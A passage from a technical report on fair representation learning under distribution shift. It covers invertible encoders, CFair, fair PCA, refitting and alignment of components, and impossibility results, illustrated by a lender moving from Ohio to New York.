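Normalizing flows need continuous features, and much of the data on people is categorical. For categorical data, Balunović and colleagues use a simpler invertible encoder, which they also used for their Adult results. When x can take only finitely many values, an invertible encoder just relabels them. Their Lemma 5.4 shows that D is minimized by matching the most common value in one group with the most common value in the other, the second most common with the second most common, and so on. This encoder has no parameters to train and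 depends only on the order of the probabilities.

Suppose the only feature is housing, with the values own, rent and live with family. In Ohio, their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in group 0, and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in group 1. In group 0, the encoder puts owners in cell A, renters in cell B and people living with family in cell C. In group 1, it puts renters in A, people living with family in B and owners in C. Both groups now have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for cells A, B and C, so D is zero.

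In New York, group 1's probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, because the shares of owners and renters have swapped, and group 0's are unchanged. The frozen encoder still puts group 1's renters in cell A, which now holds only 20% of the group, and its owners in cell C, which holds 50%. D rises from zero to 0.3, the size of the shift in group 1, which is the most the bound allows. Without any encoder, D in New York would be only 0.1, because the two groups' housing has become more alike. The frozen encoder makes the groups easier to tell apart because it still corrects for a difference that has mostly disappeared.

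Refitting brings D back to zero by moving group 1's owners to cell A and its renters to cell C. If the consumer approves cell A, group 1's owners now get loans and its renters are refused, the reverse of what happened in Ohio. Refitting can also change many people's representations after a small shift. Suppose the probabilities of renting and living with family in group 1 changed from 0.41 and 0.39 to 0.39 and 0.41. With a frozen encoder, this shift of 0.02 would raise D by at most 0.02. Refitting would swap the cells of the two values, changing the representation of 80% of the group.

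## Conditional fair representations

Fair normalizing flows match the two groups' representations overall, which serves demographic parity. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) aims at equalized odds instead. Its method, CFair, matches the groups separately within each label. For the lender, repayers in the two groups should have similar distributions of z, and so should defaulters, but the distributions for repayers and defaulters may differ.

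CFair trains four networks together: the encoder, a classifier h, and one adversary for each label value. The adversary c₀ predicts the group from z among people with y = 0, and c₁ does so among those with y = 1. The producer needs each person's a during training, because the adversaries learn to predict it, but the encoder takes only x. Unlike flows, CFair is therefore attribute-blind, so the New York branch would not have to record anyone's group.

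### Balanced error rate

CFair scores both the classifier and the adversaries by balanced error rate (BER), which Zhao and colleagues define as the false positive rate plus the false negative rate. Other definitions halve this sum. Under Zhao and colleagues' definition, BER is 0 when every prediction is correct and 1 when the predictions are always the same.

Ordinary error weights the two rates by how common each class is, so mistakes on a rare class add little to it. In the Adult data, 24.6% of people earn more than $50,000. A classifier that predicts a low income for everyone is wrong only 24.6% of the time, but its BER is 1.

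The same problem is worse for an adversary, because it can make the groups seem hidden when they are not. About 85% of Adult's high earners are men. Suppose an encoder gives a certain value of z to 10% of the high-earning men and 50% of the high-earning women. The statistical distance within this label is then 0.4. But men with that value still outnumber women with it, by 8.5% of all high earners to 7.5%, so an adversary that minimizes ordinary error will guess "man" for everyone, and the encoder will get no signal that z reveals the group. Guessing "woman" at that value and "man" otherwise gives a BER of 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, compared with 1 for a constant guess.

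### The objective

The encoder and the classifier minimize the following quantity, while the two adversaries maximize it:

BER(h) − λ[BER₀(c₀) + BER₁(c₁)]

BER(h) measures the errors in predicting y. BER₀ and BER₁ measure the errors in guessing the group among people with y = 0 and y = 1, respectively. The positive weight λ sets how much hiding the group matters relative to predicting y.

The best adversary within a label has a BER of 1 − D, where D is the statistical distance between the groups within that label. Writing D₀ and D₁ for the two distances, the objective with the best possible adversaries is

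BER(h) + λ(D₀ + D₁) − 2λ

The last term is a constant, so the encoder trades off prediction error against D₀ + D₁. The bound of Madras and colleagues uses the same sum to limit every classifier's equalized odds gap, but only for the label used in training.

An error rate has no useful gradient, so in practice Zhao and colleagues replace each one with log-loss, weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency. On Adult, a mistake about a high earner counts about three times as much as one about a low earner. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversaries leaves z unchanged in the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient in the backward pass. The same update then improves the adversaries' predictions and changes the encoder so that z is harder to predict from.

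### Equalized odds and accuracy parity

Accuracy parity holds when a classifier has the same error rate in both groups. Equalized odds does not guarantee it, because a group with more repayers has more chances to suffer false negatives and fewer to suffer false positives. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any classifier h,

error gap ≤ base-rate gap × BER(h) + 2 × equalized odds gap

The equalized odds gap here is the larger of two differences between the groups, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates.

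For the proof, let π be a group's base rate. The group's error rate is π × (its false negative rate) + (1 − π) × (its false positive rate). If both groups had the overall false negative rate, their first terms would differ by the base-rate gap times that rate. The overall rate is a weighted average of the two groups' actual rates, so it lies between them, and their deviations from it add up to the difference between the groups' rates. That difference is at most the equalized odds gap. Multiplying each deviation by a base rate, which is at most 1, cannot increase it. The second term works the same way with false positives, and adding the two results gives the theorem.

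When equalized odds holds exactly, Zhao and colleagues also derive an equation:

error gap = base-rate gap × |false positive rate − false negative rate|

So an imperfect classifier can have equal error rates in both groups. If it approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group, its false positive and false negative rates are both 0.2, and it is wrong about 20% of each group whatever the base rates are. For base rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the theorem alone would allow an error gap of up to 0.08.

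### Results on Adult and COMPAS

In 2019, Zhao and colleagues compared CFair with four other systems built on the same base network: a variant called CFair-EO that uses BER only for the adversaries, the method of Madras and colleagues, the method of Edwards and Storkey, and a network with no fairness term. The table describes the two datasets.

| Dataset | Training / test size | Label | Base rates |
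|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 30,162 / 15,060 | Income of at least $50,000 | Men 31.0%, women 11.3% |
| COMPAS | 4,320 / 1,852 | Reoffending within two years | White 40.0%, Black 52.9% |

On Adult, every system except CFair had an error gap of around 0.12, while CFair's fell almost to zero at λ = 1,000. CFair, CFair-EO and the method of Madras and colleagues all had a small equalized odds gap. CFair-EO's gap was smaller than that of the Madras method, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to CFair-EO's two separate adversaries and its use of log-loss.

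CFair's accuracy parity on Adult came with more errors overall. The equation above suggests why. If a classifier roughly satisfies equalized odds, an error gap of 0.12 with a base-rate gap of 0.196 means that its false negative and false positive rates differ by about 0.6. It misses most high earners and rarely mistakes a low earner for one, but it can still be accurate because three quarters of people are low earners. CFair has to bring the two rates together, which adds false positives among low earners, the larger class. On COMPAS, where both labels are common, CFair reduced all the gaps and lost less accuracy than the other fair methods.

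Both test sets came from the same source as the training data, so these results concern equalized odds without a shift.

### What the encoder depends on

CFair's encoder depends on all three things that can influence a preprocessor: the data distribution, the labels and the classifier. The data distribution affects the encoder through the class weights and through the adversaries, which learn how the groups differ in the source sample. The labels affect it because the classifier predicts them and the adversaries predict group membership within each label class. The classifier affects it through the gradient of BER(h).

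A producer can't remove CFair's dependence on the classifier by dropping the first term of the objective, because an encoder that gave everyone the same z would be optimal for the remaining adversarial terms. Flows avoid this problem because they are invertible, and the method of Madras and colleagues avoids it with a reconstruction term that preserves information about x. CFair is not invertible and has no reconstruction term, so only the classifier makes z informative. It therefore depends on joint training more than the other methods covered so far, which makes it a good test of whether joint training causes failures under shift.

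### When only base rates change

Suppose that a different share of each group repays in New York than in Ohio, but that repayers and defaulters within each group have the same distribution of features in both states. Asiaee and Aryan prove in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) that a frozen classifier then keeps its true and false positive rates in each group, because neither rate depends on how common repayers are. If the classifier satisfied equalized odds in Ohio, it therefore also does in New York.

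Approval rates do change, because they mix the two rates in proportion to the base rate π:

approval rate = π × true positive rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate

The earlier classifier approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds in every row of the table.

| Base rates, groups 0 and 1 | Approval rates | Demographic parity gap | Error rates | Share of approved who repay |
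|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% and 50% | 0 | 20% and 20% | 80% and 80% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 56% and 44% | 0.12 | 20% and 20% | 86% and 73% |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 56% and 56% | 0 | 20% and 20% | 86% and 86% |

The parity gap of 0.12 is the base-rate gap, 0.2, times the difference between the true and false positive rates, 0.6. Under equalized odds, the parity gap can't exceed the base-rate gap, as Zhao and colleagues also prove. A lender that sees approval rates diverge in New York therefore can't conclude that the encoder has stopped working. Approval rates stay equal only if both base rates move by the same amount, as in the last row, or if the classifier does no better than chance.

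Experiments agree with the theory. On synthetic data, Asiaee and Aryan found an equalized odds gap of about 0.03 at every shift size, while the parity gap rose from near zero to more than 0.2. Parikh and colleagues tested frozen representations from two versions of fair normalizing flows, one that matches the groups overall and one that matches them within each label. They trained both on data with equal base rates, then tested them on data with 75% of one group's positive examples removed. With overall matching, the parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With within-label matching, the equalized odds gap fell from 0.05 to 0.03, but the parity gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32.

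These experiments confirm the arithmetic, but the researchers created the shifts by changing only the base rates. The experiments don't show whether only the base rates would change when a lender actually moves to another state.

### When features change within a label

Whether a pure change in base rates is plausible depends partly on whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) notes that such shifts are natural when the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. If a disease becomes more common, its symptoms can stay the same. In lending, the features mostly cause the label, since income and debt affect whether someone repays. A change in incomes then changes both the base rate and the features of people who repay.

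Suppose z is either high or low. In both groups and both states, 80% of people with a high z repay, compared with 20% of people with a low z. In Ohio, half of each group has a high z, so a lender that approves only people with a high z approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters, as before. In New York, incomes in group 1 are higher, and 70% of the group has a high z, so its base rate rises from 0.5 to 0.62. The table compares this with a pure change in base rates of the same size.

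| Group 1 in New York | Base rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the base rate changes | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 57% |
| Incomes change | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 70% |

Group 0 still has rates of 0.80 and 0.20, so equalized odds holds in the first row and fails in the second. Both rows use the same encoder and classifier, and a high z means the same thing in both. The lender couldn't work out which row it was in from the new base rates.

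A frozen classifier is a yes/no test, so its false positive rate in a group can change by at most the statistical distance between that group's defaulters in Ohio and in New York. Its true positive rate is limited in the same way by the distance between the group's repayers. The violation of equalized odds, measured as the difference in true positive rates between the groups plus the difference in false positive rates, is therefore at most its Ohio value plus four distances, one for each combination of group and label. In the example, the two distances for group 1 are 0.10 and 0.17, and the violation rises by exactly their sum. Schumann, Wang and colleagues (2019) prove a version for finite samples in *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains*. They point out that each combination counts equally in the bound, however few people it contains, whereas ordinary bounds on accuracy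 under shift can give little weight to a small group.

All four distances are zero when only base rates change. When features change within a label, CFair's training does not limit the distances, because its adversaries compared the groups only on data from Ohio.

Such a change can occur when the mix of people who share a label changes. Repayers might include salaried workers and the self-employed, and if the mix changes in one group, the features of its repayers change overall even if they stay the same within each type of worker. Parikh and colleagues describe a related problem with matching within labels. If patients with the same label tend to have more severe disease in one group, the encoder must give the same z to patients of different severity, so z no longer means the same thing in both groups.

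Evidence from hospitals suggests that real shifts are often the harmful kind. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained chest X-ray models on data from Boston and tested them on five other datasets. They used six training algorithms, including an adversarial one that matches groups within each label and another that matches them overall. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and sensitive attribute, the models with smaller gaps in error rates in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. Both base rates and images had shifted.

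Their results also complicate the case for matching within labels. The algorithm that matches groups overall had the smallest average gap on outside data, even though the gaps measured were in false positive or false negative rates. The proof that favors matching within labels no longer applies once features change within a label, so which method does better has to be tested empirically.

### Refitting with adversaries

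To refit CFair for New York, the producer needs people whose label and group it knows, with enough of them in even the rarest of the four combinations. High-earning women make up about 3.7% of Adult, so a random sample of 2,000 people would contain about 74 of them, and one adversary would have to learn to distinguish them from high-earning men using only those 74 examples. Matching within labels widened the equalized odds gap from 0.20 to 0.28 when Parikh and colleagues tried it on a dataset about crime in US communities, where one combination had fewer than 80 rows.

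Adversarial training makes it hard to know whether a refit has worked, since an adversary may fail to recover the group simply because it is weak. Song and colleagues show that an adversary's score gives an upper limit on the information about the group in z only if the adversary is optimal. Otherwise, the producer would have to raise the limit by the adversary's shortfall from the optimum, which is unknown. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports a case in biology where the adversary's success declined during training, but a new classifier trained on the finished representation could still recover the attributes. A producer who refits CFair should therefore train new adversaries on the frozen result, using data not used in the refit. Holding out this data leaves even fewer examples in the small combinations.

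The weight λ must also be tuned again, because a value that balanced accuracy and fairness in Ohio may not do so in New York. Zhao and colleagues tried values up to 1,000 on Adult but only up to 10 on COMPAS, where they also trained for fewer rounds at the highest value. Each value tried means training all four networks again. As with flows, anyone else who uses the representation must also retrain their models after a refit.

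Some of this difficulty is avoidable. Schumann and colleagues combined plentiful source data with a small labelled sample from the target. Their first design aimed only at equal false positive rates, which is half of equalized odds, so they trained its adversaries only on people with a negative label. One adversary predicted the group, and two others, one for each group, predicted whether a person came from the source or the target. They then replaced the adversaries with a direct penalty on differences between the distributions of predictions, and found training more stable. But the penalty acts on one classifier's predictions, so it does not guarantee fairness for other classifiers that consumers might train on z.

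## Fair PCA

Fair PCA, in its basic form, depends only on the data, while CFair's encoder also depends on the labels and the classifier. A producer can fit fair PCA without training a classifier, so if fair PCA also fails after a shift, joint training cannot be the cause.

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarizes many features with a few numbers. It finds the direction in feature space along which people vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first along which they vary most, and so on until it has k directions, called components. A person's representation z is their position along each component.

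### Two meanings of fair PCA

Researchers use the name "fair PCA" for two aims. The first is to hide group membership. In *Convex Formulations for Fair Principal Component Analysis*, Olfat and Aswani (2018) judge a projection by the largest gap between the two groups that any classifier in a chosen family can produce at any threshold. If the family contains every yes/no test, this gap is the statistical distance D. Their method, which covers smaller families such as linear classifiers, limits the differences between the groups' means and covariance matrices after projection. A covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how features vary together.

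The second aim is to summarize both groups equally well. Rebuilding a person's features from z introduces some error, and when PCA is fitted to everyone, that error may be larger for one group. In 2018, Samadi and colleagues proposed minimizing the worse-off group's excess error, which is its error beyond that of the best projection for that group alone. *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* (2026) notes that this takes at most one component more than the target number. *Achieving Fair PCA Using Joint Eigenvalue Decomposition* (2025) defines fair PCA as equal reconstruction loss in both groups. In *Fair PCA, One Component at a Time*, Matakos, Ciaperoni and Mannila (2025) choose the components in sequence, so that a user can drop the later ones as in ordinary PCA.

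A projection can fail completely at the first aim even when it achieves the second perfectly. Suppose there are two features, each with variance 1 within each group, and the group means are (−5, 0) and (5, 0). Keeping only the first feature loses the same amount of information about each group, and no other single component would do better for either. But the sign of z reveals almost everyone's group.

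*Fair Streaming Principal Component Analysis* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2023) compared the two versions on the Adult dataset, using two components and a nonlinear classifier. The demographic parity gap was 0.19 with ordinary PCA, 0.15 with the method of Samadi and colleagues, and 0.07 with a method that hides the group. Only the version that hides the group produces a fair representation in this report's sense, so "fair PCA" refers to that version from here on.

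### Removing the difference in means

*Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues, 2023) starts from the ideal that no function of z should help predict the group. A linear projection cannot always achieve this. Suppose everyone in group 0 is at the origin of a plane and the members of group 1 are spread evenly around a circle centred on the origin. Projecting onto any line leaves group 0 at zero and moves almost all of group 1 to nonzero values, so checking whether z is zero reveals almost everyone's group.

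Fair PCA therefore weakens the requirement in two ways. It considers only linear functions of z, and it requires them only to be uncorrelated with a rather than independent of it.

Let U be a matrix whose k columns are the components, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, so that z = Uᵀx. Let f be the mean of x in group 1 minus its mean in group 0, and let p be the share of people in group 1. A linear score wᵀz + b then has the following covariance with a:

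Cov(wᵀz + b, a) = p(1 − p) × wᵀUᵀf

This is zero for every choice of w only if Uᵀf = 0, which means that every component is at right angles to f. The two groups then have the same mean in z. The best projection that meets this condition takes three steps to compute:

1. Compute f, and build a matrix R whose d − 1 columns span all the directions at right angles to f, where d is the number of features.
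2. Run ordinary PCA on Rᵀx. The components are the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix with the k largest eigenvalues, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. Put these eigenvectors in a matrix Λ.
3. Set U = RΛ.

The producer needs each person's group to compute f, but applying U requires only x, so fair PCA is attribute-blind in use.

*LEACE* (2023), which presents a related method for removing a concept from a model's internal representations, proves that when, and only when, the groups have equal means, no linear predictor of the group achieves a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss such as log-loss. But as with the prototypes of Zemel and colleagues, equal means do not guarantee equal approval rates.

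### When equal means are enough

Equal means are enough for the guarantee to cover every classifier, linear or not, if the features in each group follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution and the two groups have the same covariance matrix. A projection of a normal distribution is also normal, and its mean and covariance determine it. The groups share a covariance and fair PCA gives them the same mean, so their representations have identical distributions and D is zero.

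The groups can still be easy to distinguish if their covariances differ. Suppose z is a single number with mean 0 in both groups and standard deviation 1 in one group and 2 in the other. A lender who approves everyone above 1.36 approves 9% of the first group and 25% of the second. Also approving everyone below −1.36 doubles the gap between the groups, and D is 0.32.

Kleindessner and colleagues offer a variant that also matches the groups' covariances. An exact match may be impossible, for example if one group varies more in every direction, so the variant ranks the directions perpendicular to f by how much the groups' variances differ along them, keeps the l directions with the smallest differences, and runs PCA within those. A smaller l gives a closer match but discards more information.

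The equal opportunity version of fair PCA applies the basic procedure only to people with y = 1. In the lender example, f becomes the difference between the two groups' mean features among repayers, and the projection removes that difference. This version needs labels but still doesn't need a classifier.

A producer generally cannot match the groups' means both overall and within each label. Suppose that in both groups, repayers have mean r and defaulters have mean s. If the groups' base rates of repayment are π₀ and π₁, their overall means differ by (π₁ − π₀)(r − s). This difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or if r = s, and when r = s a linear classifier can do little to separate repayers from defaulters.

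In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that this conflict exists and demonstrate it on chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The label was a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After they matched the overall means, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

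### What the fit depends on

The basic method takes as inputs the features, the group memberships and the number k. It uses no classifier or prediction error, so Huang and colleagues are mistaken in saying, when they describe a test on drifting data, that fair PCA requires joint optimization with a classifier.

Fair PCA uses the difference between the two groups' means in the source population to determine which direction to remove, and the covariances to determine which of the remaining directions to keep. If the two groups have different covariances, their shares of the population also matter, because the larger group has more influence on which directions have the most variance.

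Even without a shift, the means match exactly only on the sample used for fitting. Olfat and Aswani bound this kind of sampling error. For two components and a fresh sample of 30,000 people, their bound implies with 95% confidence that the largest gap any linear classifier can produce in the population exceeds the largest gap in the sample by at most 0.094. Like the other guarantees based on samples, the bound covers only the population sampled.

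Kleindessner and colleagues also describe an optional setting that makes fairness depend on the consumer. To regain some accuracy, the producer can append the ordinary PCA representation, multiplied by a small number λ, to z. A consumer whose training method penalizes large weights will make little use of the appended numbers. But a consumer who wants to discriminate can divide them by λ to recover the ordinary PCA representation, however small λ is.

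### Results on Adult

Kleindessner and colleagues tested fair PCA on Adult with sex as the sensitive attribute, averaging the results over ten random splits into training and test data. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the classes with a flat boundary, on each representation, along with two classifiers that can use curved boundaries, a small neural network and a kernel SVM. The table gives the demographic parity gaps.

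| Components | Method | Linear SVM | Neural network | Kernel SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary PCA | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 2 | Fair PCA | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 10 | Ordinary PCA | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 10 | Fair PCA | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 10 | Fair PCA with covariance matching | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

With two components, fair PCA removed most of the gap for all three classifiers. With ten, it still worked for the linear SVM but reduced the neural network's gap only from 0.20 to 0.16 and left the kernel SVM's gap at 0.16. The additional components contain information about sex that a difference in means does not capture, and a classifier with a curved boundary can use it. The training and test data came from the same population, so distribution shift did not cause this weakness.

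Predicting a low income for everyone leaves no gap and is right 75.1% of the time, so some of the small gaps are less impressive because the classifier was barely more accurate than that, or no more accurate. The linear SVM was 77.3% accurate with fair PCA and two components, and 75.1% accurate with covariance matching. The neural network's gap of 0.07 is better evidence for covariance matching, since the network was still 82.9% accurate, down from 88.2% with the basic method.

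### When the difference in means turns

This example shows how a shift affects a frozen projection when fair PCA starts out perfect. Suppose the lender uses three independent, normally distributed features with variances 1, 1 and 4 within each group. In Ohio, the groups' means differ by f = (2, 0, 0). Fair PCA with k = 2 discards the first feature and keeps the other two. The third feature has the larger variance, so it becomes the first coordinate of z, and the second feature becomes the second. The groups' covariances are equal, so D is zero.

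In New York, the variances are the same and the difference between the group means is just as large, but its direction has rotated by 30 degrees, to (1.73, 1, 0). The frozen projection still discards the first feature, but it keeps the second, where the means now differ by 1, or one standard deviation. A linear adversary with a cut-off halfway between the two means classifies the group correctly 69% of the time, and D is 0.38. If the lender approves everyone whose second coordinate is above group 0's mean, it approves 50% of group 0 and 84% of group 1.

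The table compares this with other changes in f. The leak is the difference that remains in z, in standard deviations.

| Difference in means in New York | Leak | D | Best adversary's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0), as in Ohio | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| (4, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| (1.73, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.20 | 60% |
| (1.73, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.38 | 69% |
| (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 0.68 | 84% |

If the difference between the groups doubles in size but keeps the same direction, the frozen projection still hides the group completely. Frozen flows do worse after this shift because they correct for a difference of a fixed size, whereas fair PCA discards the whole direction. Fair PCA therefore also loses any information in that direction about who will repay, even for comparisons within a group.

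If the difference turns towards the third feature instead of the second, the leak is half as large, because the third feature varies twice as much within each group, which makes the same difference harder to detect. In the last row, the difference has turned by 90 degrees, so the projection discards a feature that no longer distinguishes the groups and keeps the one that does. The adversary then does as well as it would with the raw features.

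A change in base rates can rotate the difference between the group means in this way. If group 1's base rate rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while repayers and defaulters keep their features, the group's mean moves by 0.2(r − s), towards the mean of the repayers. A useful representation has to separate repayers from defaulters, so some of this movement appears in z. If their means in z are 2 standard deviations apart, the leak is 0.4 standard deviations. This change would not affect the equal opportunity variant, which compares only repayers.

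### Signs and order of the components

Refitting the projection in New York removes the leak. The new f is (1.73, 1, 0). The components at right angles to it are the third feature, with variance 4, and the combination −0.5x₁ + 0.87x₂, with variance 1. Both groups have the same mean on each component, so D is zero again. The calculation is also fast. In one comparison by Kleindessner and colleagues, fitting fair PCA and then a classifier took 0.04 seconds on average.

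The refit can still break a frozen classifier by reversing coordinates, as with fair normalizing flows. If u is an eigenvector of a matrix, so is −u, and both are equally good solutions for the method. Two components therefore allow four combinations of signs, and ten allow 1,024.

Refitting can also change the order of the components, because PCA sorts them by variance. Suppose the third feature's variance in New York is 0.5 instead of 4. The combination of the first two features now has the larger variance, so it becomes the first coordinate and the third feature becomes the second. If an applicant repays exactly when the third feature is positive, a lender that approves everyone with a positive first coordinate was always right in Ohio. After the refit, the lender's rule uses a number unrelated to repayment and is right half the time, although the parity gap is still zero. The fall in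 variance would have done no harm without the refit, because the frozen projection would still have put the third feature first.

Components are least stable when their variances are nearly equal. If two features have the same variance and no correlation, any pair of perpendicular directions in their plane is a valid solution. If their correlation is instead 0.01, the components must lie at 45 degrees to the features. A small change in the population, or even a new sample from the same one, can therefore rotate the coordinates substantially.

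### Aligning new components with old ones

A producer can remove these ambiguities by aligning the new components with the old ones. The simplest way is to match each new component to the old one closest to it in direction, ignoring sign, then put the new components in the old order and reverse any that point the opposite way from their match. This works when each new component has a clear match.

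When components have rotated because their variances are similar, the producer can instead align the whole new set with the old one as closely as possible, using orthogonal Procrustes alignment. The producer multiplies U_new by a k × k matrix Q, which may rotate or reflect the coordinates. The best Q is ABᵀ, where AΣBᵀ is the singular value decomposition of U_newᵀU_old. The alignment needs no labels, and it cannot make the representation less fair, because applying the same invertible map to both groups leaves D unchanged.

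In the example with the swapped columns, this calculation puts the third feature back in first place and corrects any reversed signs. The second coordinate becomes −0.5x₁ + 0.87x₂, which is still 30 degrees from the original second feature. If the lender's rule used the sign of that coordinate, 17% of group 0 would get a different decision than under the frozen projection. Alignment cannot remove this difference, because the original second feature now reveals the group.

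Another option is to express the projection in the original features. Kleindessner and colleagues note that UUᵀx describes the same projected point as z, but with d numbers instead of k. These numbers stay the same if the columns of U are reordered, rotated or change sign, because (UQ)(UQ)ᵀ = UUᵀ for any orthogonal Q. The method in *LEACE* also keeps the original coordinates and has a unique solution that changes the data as little as possible.

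This option has a drawback for a frozen classifier. In Ohio, the first coordinate of UUᵀx is always zero, so the training data can't determine its weight. After the refit in New York, that coordinate equals 0.25x₁ − 0.43x₂. If training penalized large weights, the unused weight would have been set to zero and the coordinate would not affect predictions. Otherwise, the weight might have stayed at an arbitrary starting value, and the coordinate could then change predictions.

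Alignment cannot help if the refit keeps different information. Suppose the lender had used only one component. In Ohio, that component would have been the third feature. In New York, where that feature's variance is down to 0.5, it would be the combination of the first two features, which is at right angles to the old component. The producer would have to keep the old component, which is still fair in this case, or ask the consumer to refit the classifier.

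### Streaming data

Lee and colleagues' fair streaming PCA processes data one example at a time to save memory, rather than to adapt to distribution shift. The algorithm never stores the full dataset or a d × d covariance matrix, which allowed them to apply it to more than 160,000 full-resolution photographs of faces.

The algorithm works in two phases. The first estimates the directions to remove: the difference in means and, optionally, the directions in which the groups' second moments (the averages of products of features) differ most. The second holds these directions fixed and estimates the k components from later data. The accuracy guarantee assumes that the two group distributions stay fixed throughout the stream, and Lee and colleagues list data that change over time as a possible extension.

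If the population changes during the second phase, the algorithm continues to remove the old directions. If it changes during the first, the running averages mix the two populations. In the three-feature example, if the first phase included equal numbers of applicants from Ohio and New York, the algorithm would estimate a difference of (1.87, 0.5, 0), which is 15 degrees from the correct direction in each state. Removing that direction would leave the groups about half a standard deviation apart in both states, and an adversary would guess the group correctly about 60% of the time.

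## Why no fixed representation is fair on every population

Fair PCA can reveal group membership after a distribution shift, even though it is trained without a classifier. Lechner and colleagues proved that a better encoder cannot solve this problem, because any encoder that keeps information a classifier can use is unfair on some population.

### Three kinds of data user

Whether a representation is fair depends partly on what the consumer wants to do with it. Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of consumer. The malicious and accuracy-driven kinds correspond to what Madras and colleagues call adversarial and indifferent vendors.

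| Data user | Aim | The representation is fair if | Effect of adding a feature to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | To discriminate against a group | Every classifier on z is fair | Same or worse |
| Accuracy-driven | To make as few errors as possible | Every classifier with the lowest possible error is fair | Better or worse |
| Fairness-driven | To be both fair and accurate | Some classifier on z is fair and accurate enough | Same or better |

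An extra feature gives every consumer more classifiers to choose from. A consumer searching for the most unfair classifier, or for a fair and accurate one, will therefore do at least as well as before. An accuracy-driven consumer picks the classifier with the fewest errors, which may be more or less fair than the one they would have picked without the extra feature.

A producer cannot certify features one at a time, because a malicious consumer may be able to combine them to identify a person's group. In one example, two yes/no features are each positive for half of each group, so neither reveals group membership alone. But the features agree for everyone in one group and disagree for everyone in the other, so together they identify the group perfectly.

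Fairness-driven consumers have the least need for a fair representation. If the raw features determine the label, a perfect classifier on those features satisfies equalized odds in any population, so these consumers need no preprocessing. Fair representations exist mainly because of the other two kinds of consumer, and the impossibility results concern the malicious kind.

### The argument for demographic parity

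The argument has four premises:

1. The producer fixes the encoder before knowing the population, so a person with given features and group gets the same z everywhere.
2. At least two people get different values of z.
3. The consumer may use any yes/no rule on z.
4. The guarantee has to hold for every population that can be formed from these people, in any proportions.

The second and third premises imply that the consumer can use a rule that approves some people and refuses others. Claim 1 of Lechner and colleagues is that for any such rule, some population has a demographic parity gap close to the maximum.

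To prove it, we need people from one group whom the rule approves and people from the other group whom it refuses. If the rule makes both decisions within each group, such people exist. If it makes only one decision within some group, say approving all of group 0, then it must refuse somebody in group 1, because it does not approve everyone. A population with half its probability on the approved members of one group and half on the refused members of the other has approval rates of 100% and 0%, so the gap is 1.

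By Corollary 1, if z is not the same for everyone, some decision rule based on z gives different decisions for different values of z, and that rule has a gap of 1 on some population. The statistical distance D is also 1 on that population. An encoder can therefore guarantee fairness on every population only by giving everyone the same z, which makes z useless for prediction.

The proof uses only the rule's decisions, not a loss function, training set, labels or the producer's intended classifier. The result therefore applies equally to flows, CFair, fair PCA and hand-written encoders. It also covers attribute-aware encoders, because the proof allows z to depend on the group. Joint training may affect how badly a preprocessor does on a particular new population, but the result holds with or without it.

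The proof also applies to consumers who mean no harm. If a lender trains an accurate and fair classifier in Ohio and then freezes it, Claim 1 applies because the classifier approves some people and refuses others. The claim applies equally to rules that use the raw features, so it gives no reason to prefer raw data to a fair representation, or any one method to another.

### The version for equalized odds

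Equalized odds depends on true labels, so Lechner and colleagues fix the labelling rule, which determines who would repay, and vary only the mix of people. They show that almost any decision rule then violates equalized odds on some population. For example, half the population could be people from group 0 who would repay and whom the lender approves, and the other half people from group 1 who would also repay but whom it refuses. The true positive rate is then 1 for group 0 and 0 for group 1.

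Besides the constant rules, there are two exceptions, a classifier that is always right and one that is always wrong. Each has the same error rates in both groups on any population. A perfect classifier therefore satisfies equalized odds however the mix of people changes, but its demographic parity gap equals the difference between the groups' base rates.

The proof considers the four combinations of true label and decision. If a rule is neither constant, nor always right, nor always wrong, at least three of these combinations contain people, so at least two share a true label. Usually one of these two has members of one group and the other has members of the other group, which gives the population above. In the remaining case, everyone in both combinations belongs to the same group. The proof then compares groups that have no true label in common and sets the undefined error rates to zero.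 This case depends on that convention, because if no one in a group repays a lender, that group has no true positive rate to compare.

### Two tasks in one population

Theorem 1 of Lechner and colleagues concerns a change of task with no change of population. Suppose one consumer wants to predict who will repay a loan and another wants to predict who will still be a customer in two years. The theorem states that no representation can do all of the following:

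- guarantee equalized odds for every classifier when the label is repayment;
- guarantee equalized odds for every classifier when the label is staying;
- allow a perfect classifier for each task.

It assumes that both groups are present, that base rates differ between them for at least one task, and that the two labels are neither identical nor exact opposites.

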